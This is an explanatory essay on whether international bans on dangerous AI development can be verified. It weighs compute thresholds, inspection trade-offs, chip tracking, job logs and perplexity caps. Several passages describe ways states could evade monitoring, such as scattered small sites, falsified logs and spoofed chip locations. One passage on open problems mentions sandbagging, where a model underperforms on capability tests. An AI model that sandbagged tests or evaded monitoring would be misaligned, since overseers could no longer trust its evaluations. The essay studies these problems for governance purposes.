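# Technical and Political Obstacles to Verifying AI Prohibitions

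## Two ways a ban can be impossible to verify

Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have relied on satellites, inspectors and exchanged records to do this. When somebody proposes an international ban or strict limit on dangerous forms of artificial intelligence (AI), a common reply is that nobody could check it, so no state would sign it. By December 2026 no state had signed a binding limit on how powerful an AI system it may build, though the reason may not be verification.

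Calling an AI ban unverifiable can mean two things, which need different answers. Consider a proposed rule that forbids training runs (the computations that create or improve AI models) above a set size unless the state declares them in advance and lets others monitor them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses nearly this rule as a test case, in an imagined deal between the United States and China. A critic who calls this rule unverifiable may mean that a violator would escape detection however much access the inspectors had. Or the critic may accept that inspectors with full access would catch the violator, but doubt that any government would let them in, given everything else they would see. A more sensitive instrument would help with the first problem but not the second, where the concern is that inspectors already see too much.

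### What there is to check

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both need compute, meaning processing power and the specialised chips that supply it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reports that as of 2025 the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. A compute threshold is a rule that applies once a training run uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

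Most proposals focus on compute because chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw electricity. The other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are information, and a state that has handed over or deleted information cannot easily show that it kept no copy.

Even so, a state could break the running rule in several ways. It could declare a run and lie about its size. It could use a known data center for undeclared work, perhaps by splitting one large run into many small jobs. Or it could build a secret data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises the problem around this division between declared and undeclared uses of compute, since evidence that settles one may reveal little about the other. For example, even a perfect audit of every declared run would not reveal a secret data center.

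The undeclared part is harder to verify because a state can demonstrate a capability it has, but to show that it lacks one, or that no secret team exists, it has to supply enough indirect evidence to make the secret implausible. Harack and colleagues point out a partial solution for compute. The world's stock of advanced chips is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the smaller any hidden violation must be. Secret chip production would undermine this accounting, but a country that uses money and engineers for known factories has less of both for hidden ones.

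### What verification is for

Verification has three purposes in the literature. It detects violations, so that others can respond. It deters violations, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. It also reassures others, because a state that keeps the rules can show that it does, openly and repeatedly. Harack and colleagues compare the situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each gains more by betraying a partner who cooperates. If the players meet repeatedly, cooperation can hold, provided each player can tell when the other has betrayed it.

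In what follows, the prover is the state showing that it complies, and the verifier is the state or body checking its compliance. In most imaginable AI agreements, the United States and China would each play both roles.

Verification methods differ in how much help the verifier needs from the prover. Unilateral monitoring needs none, because a state watches another by satellite, by intercepting communications or through spies. Treaties call the lawful part of this "national technical means". Cooperative verification needs consent, because it involves site visits, records or sensors on the prover's territory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of finding unauthorised training runs or data centers along these lines, and adds a separate class for methods that depend on rules about the chips themselves. Unilateral methods can show the outline of what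 a rival is building, but they seldom show what the machines inside are computing, which is what the running rule depends on.

### A model of the trade-off

When satellites cannot settle whether a state is complying, cooperative methods such as inspections seem the obvious remedy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom use them. Arming costs both sides money, so both would be better off with a bargain that reached the same political result without the arms. The usual explanation for why states don't reach such bargains is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can always make its arming visible by opening its territory, and the explanation leaves open why it doesn't.

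They answer with a game in which a verifier and a prover divide something they both want, worth 1 in each period. Both discount the future by a factor δ below 1, so the total to be shared over time is worth 1/(1 − δ). In each period the prover may secretly invest in arms, which for the running rule means starting a forbidden training run. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the verifier detects it with probability τ, which is low when the prover stays closed and rises as the prover opens up. In a deal, the prover refrains from investing and the verifier offers it better terms in return. If the verifier detects cheating, the deal collapses and the two sides go back to arming, counter-arming or war.

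A deal must satisfy what Coe and Vaynman call a transparency requirement. With the paper's notation slightly simplified, it reads:

δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

S is the surplus, the amount the two sides together save by having a deal. N is what the prover could expect once newly armed, and P is what it is left with if the deal collapses. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, which is the chance that secret arming works times the improvement it brings, minus its cost. The left-hand side is the loss that cheating risks, times the chance that the cheating is discovered. Discovery happens either because the arming succeeds, which the model treats as immediately obvious, or because it fails and the monitoring detects it. Solving for τ gives the lowest detection rate that still deters cheating.

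The floor rises when cheating works faster or more reliably (a larger λ) and when success would shift power further (a larger gap between N and P). It falls when the cost of cheating is high or the surplus is large, since a large surplus gives the violator more to lose. In one of the paper's examples, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons matter far less when a hundred are already allowed. By the same reasoning, a treaty that caps only the very largest training runs may tolerate weaker monitoring than one that bans all large runs, unless a run slightly over the cap would bring a decisive lead.

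The model assumes that a newly armed state reveals its success at once to gain bargaining leverage. This assumption fits AI badly, because a state that secretly trained an AI system might prefer to use it quietly. Cheating would then become known less often, and the floor would be higher than the formula gives.

The security requirement concerns the verifier's behaviour:

1 + δM(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

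M(τ) is what the verifier could expect from turning against the prover, through war or an arms race, when the prover is open enough to give a detection rate of τ. C is what the prover could expect after expelling the inspectors and arming openly without immediate success. The leading 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides share before either can act. The left-hand side therefore adds up what each side could get by leaving the deal at the best time for it. If the sum exceeds everything there is to share, no division of the benefits can keep both sides in the deal.

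M grows with openness because inspections reveal more than whether the prover is complying. A visit meant to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. This puts a ceiling on τ, above which the verifier would rather use what it has learned than keep its word. The prover foresees this and refuses to be that open.

The ceiling depends partly on what is being limited. Items that are small, quick to produce or similar to permitted civilian equipment require more intrusive searches to reach any given detection rate. The ceiling also depends on what else inspectors might see. Inspectors at a civilian plant in a country with a free press learn little that was not already public, whereas inspectors at a military site in a closed state may learn about its other weapons or about dissent in its army. A trusted third party can ease the trade-off between detection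 and secrecy by doing the inspections and reporting only whether the state complied, although a rival may have spies among the third party's staff. Better satellites can sometimes remove the need for inspection altogether.

A deal with inspections is possible when the least inspection needed to detect cheating is no more than the most that states can accept without endangering their security. Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq's weapons programmes, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, and find a trade-off between transparency and security in each case.

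Two results from the model matter for AI. First, if opening up did not reduce the prover's security, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the prover could open further until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Second, a refusal to open is not evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman show in their proofs that without a deal, the prover stays closed even when both sides already know that it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

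### Three verdicts

With one change, the model gives a more exact meaning to "this cannot be verified". Coe and Vaynman assume that enough cooperation raises the detection rate to 1, because inspectors who may go anywhere at any time will find what they are looking for. That is reasonable for missiles but less obviously so for computation. An inspector standing beside a rack of chips cannot tell by looking whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers, and Harack and colleagues note that even substantial data on hardware use is not enough to sort workloads reliably when nobody is trying to hide anything. So the model needs another quantity, the best detection rate that any method could achieve with full access.

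Verifying a ban is technically infeasible when even the best achievable rate of detecting cheating, at any level of access, falls below the required minimum. A prover willing to grant full access still could not reassure anyone.

Verification is politically infeasible when some level of access reaches the floor but lies above the ceiling. The method works, but a party whose consent is necessary will not accept what it exposes. A party may also refuse because verification would cost too much money or cause too much delay. Coe and Vaynman leave inspection budgets out of their model because they consider them usually trivial next to the cost of arming. That assumption is less safe for AI, because some proposals would mean replacing chips or slowing down commercial data centers.

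In the remaining case, some level of access is both safe enough and revealing enough, but the parties still decline. In the model, a deal follows whenever both requirements hold, so a refusal means that one of the model's premises has failed. The most likely candidate is the premise that both sides want the limit, and better verification tools cannot make them want it. The model treats arms purely as an expense. A large training run also yields products, profits and scientific results, so giving one up sacrifices civilian benefits, unlike giving up a warship. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that they do not model limits that sacrifice civilian value. A state may also expect that a lead in AI will last and prove decisive. In that case, Daley argues, the leader has no reason to join even a scheme that only gives warning of a rival's progress.

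People often describe one kind of impossibility as if it were the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where verification "becomes impossible" unless a state exposes its economic or military secrets. This is a claim of political infeasibility, because the obstacle is what the state would have to reveal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats verification as a technical question throughout, but lists among its limitations that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "may bind earlier than technical limits."

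Political infeasibility is harder to tell from unwillingness, because a government that dislikes a limit has reason to complain about the inspections. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes opponents who treat each conceivable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. Coe and Vaynman would reply that such domestic quarrels are bitter only because the trade-off is usually severe, so that no acceptable inspection satisfies the hawks. A rough test is to offer the reluctant government a method that meets its stated objection. If it then raises the standard, the objection was probably not the reason for its reluctance.

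The floor is never as exact in practice as in the formula, because no government knows λ or what a rival would gain from a secret model. Each government has to decide how much doubt to accept, and analysts call the resulting standard adequate verification. Testifying on a missile treaty in 1988, US secretary of state George Shultz said that complete verification did not exist but that the treaty's procedures were good enough. An instrument's error rate narrows the range of sensible standards, but governments still have to choose one.

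### An example with invented numbers

These numbers are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions. Suppose a forbidden training run has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in each period, so λ is 0.1. Suppose also that the prover would lose 100 units if the deal collapsed (δS), and that the temptation on the right-hand side of the transparency requirement is 64. Deterrence then requires 0.1 + 0.9τ to be at least 0.64, so the floor on τ is 0.6. On the security side, suppose the verifier will tolerate a gain of up to 60 units in its prospects for a war or a race. If inspection gives it more than that, it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

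| Method | Chance of detecting a secret run | Verifier's gain from what it learns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 0.2 | 0 | Detects too little |
| Open inspection | 0.95 | 200 | Exposes too much |
| Shielded inspection | 0.7 | 20 | Meets both requirements, if the figures hold |

In the shielded version, the host covers unrelated equipment, and the inspectors get a narrow answer (over the limit or under it) from a device that both sides have examined. The engineering questions are whether anyone can build such a device for AI and whether the shielding would hide violations along with the secrets. Without a workable shielded inspection, the example is a case of political infeasibility, because open inspection would work but the host refuses it.

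The result is sensitive to these figures. If the temptation rises from 64 to 82, perhaps because a secret model now promises a bigger advantage, the floor rises to 0.8 and shielded inspection no longer suffices, although the equipment has not changed. Shielded inspection also fails if the ceiling is 10 units instead of 60, as a prover with more to hide might require, because it then exposes too much. If open inspection detects only half of secret runs because inspectors cannot tell one computation from another, and no other method does better, verification is technically infeasible, and goodwill cannot fix that. But if the original figures hold, shielded inspection works as hoped, and the prover still refuses, the obstacle is something other than verification.

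### Impossible, not ready and unfunded

A claim of technical infeasibility also applies as of a particular date, which people often don't state. "No method detects this" may mean that no method could exist, that none is ready yet, or that nobody has paid to build one.

The strongest claim, that a ban is unverifiable even in theory, needs an argument that violations leave no usable evidence. Harack and colleagues call an agreement verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it has consequences that another state could in principle observe. A promise about beliefs or intentions does not meet this standard, but a rule restricting large training runs does, because such runs use chips, power and time. To prove that the rule is strictly unverifiable, a critic would have to show that a violator could disguise all of these at once, against every instrument anyone might invent.

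The claim that verification methods are not ready yet is far easier to defend. In the same work, Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computation in data centers were not verifiable in 2025 but would be after five years of serious effort. They judge that the same effort would improve verification for AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but they expect a determined state to get past methods built into or attached to chips until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews close to ready, though their effectiveness is unclear. Both assessments are still current. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that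 need further research and testing.

Whether a ban can be verified now depends on the rule as well as on the tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey, thinks a treaty to pause training signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, since the tools for letting the machines run under supervision are not ready to deploy. An idle data center is easier to check than a running one. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, similarly compares two supervised regimes. Checking that chips only run inference with permitted models is arguably less demanding than checking that training stays under a compute limit, as the running rule requires. However, the inference-only regime allows no training at all.

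Greater access for inspectors can also make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal solutions are not yet feasible but argue that physical inspection of data centers can often replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but cites a judgment that the most demanding grade of audit, which combines surprise visits with continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". If Scher and Thiergart are right, the unfinished tools are mostly the ones that would protect secrets, and without them states can still use cruder inspections that work but reveal more. The engineering delay then becomes a political obstacle, because states may refuse to reveal that much.

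Some of the delay may be a matter of money. The field is small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers" working on the technology, and FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), counts just over 100 researchers and engineers from across the field at a one-day meeting in May 2026. Baker and colleagues list research funding and pilot programmes among the open problems, alongside unsolved questions in hardware and computer science. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices placed outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, but add that the difficulty and cost of installing them at scale are unknown. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) compares AI with nuclear weapons and forecasts that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would shrink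 to a size that nuclear treaties managed.

A funded programme might find that some violations really are undetectable. Until someone runs one, though, the lack of a method that a government cites is partly a result of its own spending decisions.

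## The claim that violations cannot be detected

A fair test of whether detection is technically infeasible should set secrecy aside and assume that the host state lets inspectors enter any building, open any machine and read any file. Critics can still argue that inspectors may not know where to look and may be unable to tell what a suspicious machine is computing. To support the claim, critics have to show that a state could gain something dangerous by breaking the rule and would probably go unnoticed.

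### How large a hidden run would be

This example sets the running rule's threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law on large AI developers. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip that went on sale in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a real training run it averages perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. They would draw 14 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 12,000 American homes.

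Newer hardware shortens the job. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began shipping in late 2024, are each about 2.5 times as fast and draw about 2 kilowatts including overheads. If they also reach 40% of their peak, ten thousand of them would finish in 116 days while drawing 20 megawatts, and the run would use 56 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of 97.

If researchers also find algorithms that are three times as efficient, the same model takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A state willing to take the original 290 days could then use about 1,300 newer chips, which together draw less than 3 megawatts.

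| Operations needed | 10,000 older chips (14 MW) | 10,000 newer chips (20 MW) | Newer chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 116 days | 4,000 (8 MW) |
| 3.3 × 10²⁵ (the same model, algorithms three times better) | 96 days | 39 days | 1,300 (2.7 MW) |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 12 days | 400 (0.8 MW) |

These figures cover only the final run. Developers usually spend a lot of compute on experiments first, so a secret project that had to invent its own methods would exceed these figures. A project that used published or stolen methods could come close to them.

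The run could also be split across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of around 5,000 chips at separate sites that train one large model together. They expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers while they are legal, and to spread out once a treaty forbids them. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, assume that spreading a run over distant sites reduces its efficiency very little. On that assumption, the 4,000-chip run could occupy eight 500-chip sites, each drawing about one megawatt. A verifier relying on power and heat would have to pick out loads of that size among ordinary factories, hospitals and offices.

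Much then depends on how many chips the verifier cannot account for. One newer chip can do about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so a secret project that stays hidden that long could reach a threshold of 10²⁶ with about 3,200 missing chips. To rule this out in a country with a million such chips, the verifier would have to know where 99.7% of them are and what they are being used for. A threshold of 10²⁵ raises that to 99.97%. Chips that left the factory before a register existed count as missing from the start.

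### When the threshold stops marking the danger

A compute threshold is useful only if dangerous models need more compute than it allows. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. He warned that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own would miss capable models, and said Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June.

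*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from the next day, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One plan for such an agreement would publish new algorithms openly, on the reasoning that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if clusters too small to monitor are already big enough. A reply on the same page pointed out that McCandlish spoke of most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute.

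Critics of verification tend to confuse a threshold that is too high with a violation that goes undetected. If a developer builds a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations under a 10²⁶ limit, the rule allowed the run, and better instruments would change nothing. Lowering the threshold would prohibit such runs but make violations harder to detect. At 10²⁵, a patient violator needs 400 newer chips, which would fit in a few rooms. Another tenfold gain in algorithms would call for a threshold of 10²⁴, and a violator would then need only 40 chips. As algorithms improve, it becomes harder to keep the rule both relevant and easy to check. This seems to be the best argument for technical infeasibility, but it shows only that the verifier's task may grow harder every year, not that a ban is uncheckable on the day it is signed.

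Some gains need no new training run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines charts that OpenAI published with its model o1, which show that o1 scored better on mathematics problems when it used more compute on each answer. The paper likens training to improving a person's intuition, and extra inference to giving the person more time to think. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a steady climb means that each further gain takes several times more compute than the one before. That limits how far a violator could get by inference alone, though compute gets cheaper as chips improve.

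The effect of inference is hard to separate from that of other changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on most of its measures starting around the time developers began scaling up inference. In the same few months, they also began relying more on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. One index, built from a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In any case, a verifier who watched only for large initial training runs would have missed most of these changes.

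Copied weights are a different problem. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte or two, which fits on a single drive, and a few servers can run it. Someone who copies the file does no training and moves no chips, so even a perfect register of chips would not reveal the copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they never leave one data center, and monitoring that data center closely. This works only if it begins before anyone has made a copy.

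Finally, a state or company may not disclose its best model. When Anthropic published measurements of its models in December 2026, the chart included three that it had never released, dated August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scored well above the company's best public one. Outsiders could see these results because Anthropic chose to publish them. Rules that apply when a product is released would not have covered these models, and a secret government programme would have no reason to publish anything. Inspectors with full access could test such a model if they knew it existed.

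### The dispute over perplexity

If compute is becoming a less reliable guide to danger, a rule might limit what training achieves instead of how much computing it takes. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over one such measure, perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers also report the same information as pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a large body of text.

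*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a metric that developers could share. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces, and on this view perplexity tracks that intelligence. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. As a first step, the post gave OpenAI's own figures, which companies normally keep secret.

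The figures covered 13 models since 2022, all tested on the same held-out portion of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

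Not everyone reads this as a lasting change of pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated research all at once in a model of about March 2026, so the steep line would show a company catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. If a treaty limit were set on this curve, negotiators would have to guess how soon a rival would reach it, and the answer would depend heavily on which of these explanations is right.

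The same figures also show that perplexity can miss improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity. GPT-5.2 was a far better model, and almost all of the gain came after pretraining.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The central objection was that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.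 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss shows very little. A developer can also produce a high loss on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears there. This trick would be easy to notice, but subtler ones probably exist. To catch them, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had suppressed. There may also be no agreed line between gaming the measure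 and legitimately changing how a model learns.

Kaplan also worried that a cap on pretraining would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan considers this method more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights the further objection that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

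Larsen and colleagues take the waiting-time problem more seriously than the rest. Under a cap, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A thief could steal these algorithms, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up almost at once. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. Still, they favour the proposal, arguing that an imperfect standard can be amended and a delay is worth having. They think a shared test set, which would make scores comparable between companies, would be fairly easy to build.

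OpenAI's limits were commitments for laboratories to make, and Kaplan's alternative was also a set of measures for laboratories, so neither company was proposing a treaty. Kaplan's measures would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. The exchange still bears on treaties. Anyone with a model and a shared test set can measure its perplexity again, so a false figure is easy to expose. But the companies disagreed over whether an accurate figure is an adequate measure of the danger, and closer inspection cannot settle that disagreement.

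### Measuring dangerous capabilities

Limiting capabilities directly would avoid proxies, if inspectors could measure capabilities. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development halted, judges more broadly in its *Summary* that, as of 2026, capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. It adds that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

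A test records what a model did on one occasion, but inspectors who want to rule out a dangerous ability have to know what the model could do with better tools, more computing time or a little extra training. Harack and colleagues list several open problems of this kind. One is sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test, whether or not its developer arranged it. Another is that several models working together may be able to do what none can do alone.

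Baker and colleagues also caution that, under any rule of this sort, inspectors could prove that a model scores below a given mark on a given test. Somebody would still have to show that the mark is related to the danger. More access can help inspectors find a hidden data center, but it does not close this gap.

### What inspectors could find with every door open

Several methods of detection make no attempt to protect secrets. Their strengths differ, and so do their weak points.

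Satellite images and power data are available now and can be collected without consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, written in 2024, describes how images can reveal industrial cooling equipment and how infrared sensors can detect the heat of a concealed data center. Electricity use gives a rough estimate of the operations performed, though it may be accurate enough to detect only large violations. To rely on these methods, a verifier must be able to recognise sites that are underground, release their heat into a lake or the sea, or sit next to a power station whose output masks their demand. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Satellites could plausibly detect an 8-megawatt building but probably not eight 1-megawatt sites. They may be most useful for directing inspectors to sites, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency,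 the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses them.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and treating the search for secret data centers as secondary, because scattered sites can operate together, covert buildings may be hard to spot, and a small number of firms make the advanced chips. Inspectors would build a register by recording each chip as it left the factory, or counting those already installed, and then use cameras and return visits to check that none had moved. This could begin almost immediately. Chips that report their own location would take longer to introduce. Servers around the world would time each chip's replies to work out where it was, but someone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake its position. A register misses smuggled chips, and the 2024 study lists domestic manufacture and the use of older chips as ways around customs records.

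Inspectors can already visit sites to confirm the number and type of machines, but visits are less effective at establishing what the machines have been doing. According to the 2024 study, inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run during a visit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could classify a chip's work from outside signs such as power use when the host is trying to mislead. They think it may be feasible if the verifier also gets temporary access to the code, because the verifier can then learn what honest work looks like on those machines.

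Inspectors could also make cheating harder instead of catching it. Training a large model across many chips requires moving enormous amounts of data between them, while answering users' questions in text requires moving very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links out of it. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access to check that nobody has added cables, but it would work only for chips the inspectors know about.

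Logs come closer to showing what a data center has done. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies record every job with its owner, chip type, running time, model and data. The companies would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheaters could defeat the basic scheme, but they think further measures could keep the error at about 6%.

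Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen want companies to cut the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, in their example from 66% to 20%, and a 6% error hardly obscures a change of that size. A ban on any run above 10²⁶ operations requires much greater accuracy. If 6% of a million newer chips could do mislabelled work, those 60,000 chips could finish the forbidden run in 19 days.

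A verifier can test logs by re-running a sample of the declared jobs. If the recorded code and data do not reproduce the recorded output, the entry is false. Inspectors who may see everything can do this on any machine they trust. Splitting a hidden run across more false entries makes detection more likely. If inspectors re-run a random 5% of all jobs and a false entry always fails, a violator who hides a run behind 10 false entries has a 40% chance of being caught, while one who uses 100 has a 99% chance.

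False entries may not always fail the check. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem the detection of code and data designed to pass it while concealing something else. They also note that the same job can give slightly different results when re-run unless engineers control for it. Re-running declared jobs cannot reveal work that nobody declared. To check for such work, the verifier has to add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done, using power meters or similar sensors. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have taken place. Most of the steps in this method still need research.

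People can reveal things that machines do not, including the existence of a secret site. Whistleblower programmes and interviews therefore depend on how many people know of a violation. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five people it is about 10%. Real insiders are not independent, since a government would pick them for loyalty and could threaten them or their families. The 2024 study notes that a state may also stop staff from contacting inspectors at all, and so suggests regular face-to-face interviews. Insiders are more likely to expose training across eight secret sites, which would involve many people, than the copying of a file of weights, which might involve one.

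If inspectors are entitled to full access, they can also see when a host blocks a visit or an interview, even if they cannot see the violation itself. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define such a refusal as a breach. This does not help with sites the inspectors don't know about.

Together, these methods would make it hard to hide anything inside a known data center for long. They are all weak against a small project run by a few loyal people on chips that were never registered. Combining the methods helps less there than their number suggests, because most of them start from a list of known sites or chips.

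### How ready the methods are

Published estimates of readiness agree more than their headlines suggest. The 2024 study found that states had used satellites, customs records and similar methods in other fields for decades. It described the methods built into chips as untested and projected that several of them would need more research. The most powerful models took about 10²⁵ operations to train when the study was published, so the violations it considered were large by the standards of the time.

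Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could begin locating chips at once. Verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run would be difficult, they wrote. They thought checking the results of model evaluations might remain infeasible for many important properties, even with the security problems solved, because the science of evaluation is young. Most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research. One of the quicker ones, a secure processor attached to each chip to check its work, might take less than two years to design and test before engineers could fit it to existing machines. They still concluded that, given enough political will, many agreements could probably be verified even if states needed them very soon.

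Baker and colleagues divided verification into six layers: features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. In 2025, only the last three, which rely on people, were close to ready.

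The most pessimistic rating comes from Harack and colleagues, who in 2025 gave data center rules a "no", changing to "yes" only after five years of serious effort. They gave a related goal, detecting and responding to an emergency in a data center, a "no", changing to "maybe" after the same effort.

Even so, the "no" in these ratings partly reflects the need to keep secrets, not only technical infeasibility. Harack and colleagues assumed that intelligence agencies and armed forces would be using AI for secret work, and that verification would have to cover this work without exposing it. A state that let inspectors see everything would be easier to verify than the case they rated. But they also assumed scattered training and rapid progress in algorithms, which remain hard to deal with under any level of access. Their five-year estimate also starts from the beginning of a serious effort, which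 no government had announced by December 2026.

### Which bans inspectors could check

Open inspection works best for verifying a ban on large training runs. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the claim that cheating would go undetected is hard to defend if the verifier began tracking chips early, since a violator would need thousands of unregistered chips and the staff to run them. At 10²⁵ the claim becomes plausible, because a few hundred chips are enough. A better argument for technical infeasibility is that any threshold high enough to verify is too high to matter. McCandlish's disclosure gives that argument some support, but Anthropic considers itself unusually efficient, and a rival that needed more compute to build an equally capable model would have more to hide.

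Bans on dangerous capabilities are harder to check and closer to what people fear. Inspectors need the right model, an honest test and some reason to believe that the test measures the danger. Full access largely gives them the right model, provided they know it exists. The other two depend on evaluation science, which lags behind the models.

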